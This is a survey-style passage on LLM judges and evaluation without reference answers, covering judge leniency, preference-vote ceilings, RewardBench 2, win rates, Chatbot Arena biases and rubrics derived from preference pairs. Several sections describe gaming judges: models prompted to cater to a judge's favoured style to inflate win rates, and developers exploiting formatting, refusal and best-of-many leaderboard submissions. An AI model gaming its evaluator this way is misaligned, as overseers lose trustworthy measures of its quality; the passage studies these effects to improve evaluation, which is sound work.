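Judges without a reference answer tend to be too generous. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) studied this in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first tested what the judge models knew about the task they were grading, then had them grade responses with and without a reference answer, varying where the reference appeared in the prompt.

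Without references, the judges often accepted incorrect answers. Adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings. The researchers compared a subset of the changed verdicts with human judgments and found that they generally agreed.

Lin and colleagues measured the same tendency by comparing the share of answers a judge accepted with the share that were correct. Across all their tasks, the share accepted exceeded the share correct by 11 to 22 percentage points. The gap was 1 to 7 points for school mathematics, where the judges could mostly work out the answer themselves, and 11 to 22 points for harder multiple-choice questions.

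*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) examined 4,530 answers from six AI systems to difficult specialist questions about a type of solar cell. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Removing the answer key reduced the judges' accuracy far more than switching judge models did. Without the key, neither of the two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

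In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses one at a time for 5,000 prompts from the Tülu preference data. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and the same judge often gave the same response a different rating when asked again. The study suggests that most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with. High ratings from such a judge are therefore poor evidence that a preferred response is good enough to use as a reference.

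Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them. An evaluator with 5,000 prompts could write verified references for 200 of them, have the judge grade the responses with and without the references, and ask people to decide the cases where the verdicts differ. If the verdicts rarely differ, or people side with the reference-free ones, the evaluator may not need references for the other 4,800 prompts. The sample should include enough difficult prompts, because an overly lenient judge is hard to detect when nearly every response is correct.

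## Using the comparisons without a reference answer

Some kinds of evaluation need only a record of which response people preferred, which a preference dataset already contains. An evaluator can use the votes to test a judge, compare new models' responses with the preferred ones, or have a language model infer the criteria behind the votes. None of these uses requires the preferred response to be correct, but each has other requirements.

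### Testing judges on human votes

An evaluator can test a judge or reward model by having it choose between the two responses in each pair and counting how often it picks the one people preferred. An LLM judge should be given each pair in both orders, because some favor whichever response comes first. The test works even when both responses are poor, since the judge only has to pick the better one.

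Disagreement between people limits how high the score can go. Suppose a share m of people choose the more popular response in a pair. A judge that always picks the popular response agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability m, while two randomly chosen people agree with probability

m² + (1 − m)²

MT-Bench annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, m would be 0.89, so no judge could be expected to match more than 89% of individual votes. If people were unanimous on 62% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling would be 81%. These are the extremes, so the true ceiling lies between 81% and 89%. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other without having better judgment.

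*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models as judges on four datasets of human choices. The table shows the results for two of the strongest.

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators with each other | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | 100 | 90% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 319 | 95% | 84.5% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | 200 | 81% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
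| InstruSum | 411 | 100% | 81.3% | 79.6% |

The best MT-Bench score of any judge was 82.5%. With only 200 pairs, each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so MT-Bench could barely separate the best judges of 2024. InstruSum, a set of summaries written to specific instructions, leaves judges more room to improve because it includes only pairs on which every annotator agreed. GPT-4o's errors there are much harder to attribute to noisy votes. But this filter also removes pairs where the choice is close, so a judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs is weak evidence of how it handles the rest of a dataset.

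The choice of pairs matters as much as the quality of the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the right response in 82.5% of the natural LLMBar pairs but only 36.4% of the adversarial ones, which is worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues also found that judges' rankings on different datasets don't always agree closely, and recommend testing on several.

### Pairs with checkable labels

An evaluator can avoid the ceiling by replacing votes with labels that someone can check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this in a test of reward models with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from real users and had not appeared in other benchmarks. The team rejected human votes as labels because preferences are subjective. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

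| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently judged it accurate | Spot checks |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then a manual check that the response was still good |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the most common answer | Manual check of every item |
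| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric for that type of request requires | Manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, while the others answer slightly altered versions | Manual check of the method, not of every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | Manual check |

The ties domain tests how a reward model scores several equally correct answers, which votes between two responses can't test. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and the reward model should score all seven correct answers above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. In an ordinary preference dataset, an annotator shown "red" and "green" may have to pick a winner, and a reward model that disagrees with this arbitrary choice loses points.

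The best reward model the team tested scored 84.1% overall, with 98.4% on focus but 66.3% on precise instructions. The overall score can therefore hide a weakness in the skill an evaluator needs.

A high score is also a better sign that a reward model can pick the best of several answers than that it can train a good assistant. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks, and the quality of their choices correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. But when they used 17 reward models to train assistants, all the moderately good ones worked about equally well, and some high-scoring models did badly because they came from a different base model than the assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse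 training results. These failures matter less here because a judge in an evaluation does something much closer to picking the best of several answers.

### Preferred responses as opponents

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, each with a fixed response from GPT-4 Turbo, and a judge decides whether a new model's response is better. A preference dataset can supply opponents in the same way. The evaluator has the new model answer each prompt, has a judge compare its answer with the preferred response, and calculates

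win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

The opponent can be a poor answer, since the judge isn't scoring resemblance to it, but it has to be good enough to win sometimes. Suppose model A's responses score 1 point above the opponent on the Bradley-Terry scale, and model B's score 2 points above. The table shows both models' expected win rates against this opponent and against one that is 4 points weaker. The last two columns assume that the judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random.

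| Opponent | A, perfect judge | B, perfect judge | A, 10% errors | B, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 73.1% | 88.1% | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| 4 points weaker | 99.3% | 99.8% | 89.5% | 89.8% |

If the judge reverses a share e of verdicts at random, a true win rate of w is recorded as e + (1 − 2e)w. Random errors therefore shrink the measured difference between two models but, on average, don't change their order. Against the competitive opponent, B's lead is still 12 points. Against the weak one, the judge would record about 85 losses for A and 82 for B in 805 comparisons, and nearly all of those losses would be judging errors.

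This is a serious problem for old preference data. A current model would presumably beat most of the responses in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, so its win rate against them would mostly depend on the judge. The evaluator can replace those responses with ones from a stronger model, but then has to run the older models against the new responses too, because win rates against different opponents aren't comparable.

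Systematic errors are worse than random ones because a model can exploit them. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimated which of 29 properties, such as friendliness or length, each judge favored for each kind of prompt. They then instructed models to write responses with a judge's three favorite properties or its three least favorite.

The largest gain was for GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its win rate against its own standard responses is 50% by definition, and catering to GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences raised it by 31.94 points when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge. The same approach gained only 0.76 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Catering to human preferences gained nothing when two of the researchers judged a sample of 80 prompts. Style alone did much less to raise the win rate under a better judge, but it could still lower it sharply. Instructing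 GPT-4 Turbo to write in the style it least preferred cut its win rate under its own judgment from 50% to 22%.

On MT-Bench, where judges rate responses from 1 to 10, the largest change from such instructions was a drop of 0.59 points, for GPT-3.5 Turbo when it judged its own responses. Li and colleagues give 0.59 as the maximum for MT-Bench, but a small model that they trained against GPT-4 Turbo's preferences lost 1.02 points. Judges have improved since 2024, so these numbers probably don't describe current ones. An evaluator can still use the same method to check a new judge before publishing win rates.

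### Rankings from live votes

Chatbot Arena avoids outdated opponents because models compete with each other and people vote on new responses. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, so it needs neither reference answers nor a fixed opponent. Separating models of similar quality takes many votes, though. If one model truly beats another 52% of the time, telling this apart from an even match takes about 2,400 votes on that pair, and a 51% win rate takes about 9,600.

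More votes don't help if voters reward something other than what the evaluator wants to measure. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for such preferences in seven datasets without specifying them in advance. They converted the two responses in each comparison into embeddings and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to represent each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how the feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

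In the Arena data, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. A model that refuses one more prompt in ten than other models could lose about 3 points of win rate. If those prompts are dangerous, the model ranks lower for behavior that a safety test would reward. Anthropic's crowdworkers showed the opposite preference, with responses that engaged with a violent or illegal request losing 14 points of win rate. When Movva and colleagues relabeled the Arena examples that favored harmful answers, safety performance on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

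These effects are correlations, and the researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so the study can't show how much voters care about accuracy. Li and colleagues examined this in about 5,200 Arena conversations from 2023. With other properties equal, a response with fewer severe errors won 63% of the time. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, so small mistakes barely affected a model's chance of winning. GPT-4 Turbo, judging the same pairs, preferred the response with fewer severe errors 76% of the time. It had an advantage because it had also labeled the errors, but the human results still suggest that an Arena ranking is a weak test of whether a model gets details right.

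Developers can exploit these preferences by training a model to format its answers more heavily or refuse less often. They could also exploit chance if a site let them enter several versions of a model and publish only the best result. If ten equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be almost 8 points too high on average. A site can prevent this by publishing every version's score or by collecting new votes for the winner.

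### Deriving rubrics from pairs

A rubric can accept answers that look nothing like the preferred response. For the invented prompt about keeping apple slices from turning brown, it might require an answer to

- recommend a treatment that slows browning
- limit the slices' contact with air
- avoid recommending anything that speeds up browning.

An answer that uses lemon juice or salted water can meet all three. The baking soda answer fails two of them, even though it shares most of its words with the preferred response.

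Several methods have a language model propose such criteria by comparing preferred and rejected responses. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a model suggest principles that could explain each vote, then grouped similar principles and kept one from each group. They counted how often each remaining principle predicted the votes correctly and discarded those that didn't help or that applied to less than 10% of the data. This left a short list of general principles for the whole dataset. In the main experiment, they derived the principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others.

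*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang et al., 2025) also produces one rubric for all prompts. Its method revises the criteria for each pair until a judge using them picks the preferred response. It then selects criteria that differ as much as possible in meaning, and stops when new pairs add little. With HelpSteer3-Preference, it stopped after 70 pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, which the method did not use to derive the rubric.

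| Judge | No rubric | Handwritten Arena-Hard prompt | Rubric from 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.4% | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.6% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 85.0% | 86.9% |

With the rubric, the smallest judge outperformed a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs (78.2%). But the handwritten prompt provided much of the same benefit and was slightly better for Qwen3 32B, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost nothing from the rubric. Over four benchmarks, however, the derived rubric beat the handwritten prompt for all three judges, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. Xie and colleagues obtained similar results when GPT-4, rather than people, labeled the pairs. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but it may also mean that the criteria are so general that almost any sensible preference data would produce them.

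General criteria such as clarity don't specify what a good answer about apples should contain. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore derive a rubric for each prompt, combining hard rules from the user's explicit instructions with principles that explain why one response was better. They keep a rubric only if a language model using it picks the preferred response. They then train one model to write rubrics from prompts alone and another to judge responses with them.

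This 8-billion-parameter system averaged 70.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best competing judge of similar size. Most of the advantage came from tests of explicit instructions. It scored 34.4% against the competitor's 20.6% on RewardBench 2's precise instructions, but only 67.0% against 65.2% on human preferences from HelpSteer3. The less explicit reasons behind human votes seem harder to recover than strict rules, which are easy to extract from a prompt and check.

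### Testing a rubric on votes it hasn't seen

*OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* (2026) check a rubric on the pair it was generated from, which is a weak test. If a judge would pick the preferred response 75% of the time without help, an irrelevant rubric that the judge ignores will also pass 75% of the time. A rubric that is too narrow passes even more easily. "Recommends lemon juice" fits the vote about apple slices, but it would wrongly reject the salted water answer, because it treats the preferred response as a reference answer.

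A better test uses other responses to the same prompt. If annotators ranked four responses, an evaluator can derive the rubric from two of them and test it on the other two. If they ranked nine, the remaining seven form 21 test pairs. Datasets with only two responses per prompt don't allow this, so the evaluator would need to collect new responses and votes.

Even a rubric that predicts new votes may not show whether a response is acceptable. If one response meets one criterion out of five and the other meets none, the rubric ranks them correctly although both are bad. *OpenRubrics* only compares responses in pairs and leaves absolute scoring as an open problem. An evaluator setting a pass mark with a rubric should have qualified people decide which criteria are essential and test the mark on individually rated responses.

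### What rubrics inherit and omit

A rubric derived from votes can reproduce whatever bias the votes contain. Findeis and colleagues showed this by reversing every label in a set of human preferences, so that the worse response was marked as preferred. With principles derived from the reversed labels, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels on 66% of new pairs, compared with 27% with its default instructions. The method recovered the preferences in the data, as intended, but it cannot distinguish good preferences from bad ones. Principles derived from Arena votes could similarly lead a judge to reward bold text and penalize refusals.

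Rubrics do make such a bias easier to find and remove, because a person can read "prefer the response that doesn't refuse" and delete it, whereas the same bias in a reward model is spread over billions of parameters. But a harmful criterion may be less obvious. For *C2* (2026), two language models wrote rubrics for 5,000 preference pairs, and they produced at least one helpful and one misleading rubric for 98% and 93% of the pairs. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a plausible rubric will improve a judge's choices.

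Omissions are harder to detect than bias because there is no written text to object to. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can measure preferences only on features that differ between its responses. Criteria derived from the comparisons therefore miss what both responses lack, which annotators' written reasons also rarely mention. How developers generate responses determines many of these gaps. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, responses from 21 models differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used the same instructions for participants, but one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and those responses differed much more in content.

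*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds missing criteria during training by comparing new responses as the assistant changes. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. In evaluation, adding a criterion changes the standard, so the evaluator would have to score the earlier models again. But without updates, a rubric based on old responses may not cover what makes newer ones better. *Rubricon* (2026) notes that much of the research never tests generated rubrics on responses from later, stronger models.

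### Errors that rubric judges share

A judge, usually another language model, still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels, comparing three inexpensive LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. The rubrics came from the benchmarks' criteria, but rubrics derived from preference pairs would need the same kind of judge.

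On all seven sets of criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with each other more than with people. On the 12 most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, made on each set, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), although independent errors would have matched only 50.3% of the time. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive LLM judges repeated most of the same errors, and taking the median verdict of several judges was never significantly better than using the most accurate one.

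Some of these errors may come from faulty labels. On the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that raters followed conventions the written criteria didn't mention. But the judges also repeated errors on cases where the raters were unanimous. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat agreement among LLM judges as a substitute for checking them against people.

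When an LLM judge rates the responses in a preference dataset, its exact ratings can be far from people's even if its rankings are useful. On HelpSteer2, the three LLM judges matched the human ratings exactly in 39% to 55% of cases, while a baseline that always gave the same ratings matched 60%. The baseline benefits from how often people gave the most common rating, and it can't tell a good response from a bad one.

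*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured errors in the simpler task of checking whether an answer contains a required point. Zhu built 210 short science answers with known contents, often replacing a missing point with a related but different statement. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and only 0.1% of the present points as missing. It was therefore too generous, while the LLM judges in the other study mostly rated responses lower than people did. The direction of a judge's errors evidently depends on the task or the judge, so an evaluator can't correct for these errors without human labels.

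Comparing the judge's verdicts with correct labels for each criterion was much more informative than measuring only how consistently the criteria rank responses. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting a few criteria could remove a large share of them. Consistency statistics alone wouldn't have revealed these errors. One common coefficient was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for perfectly correct ones (0.523).
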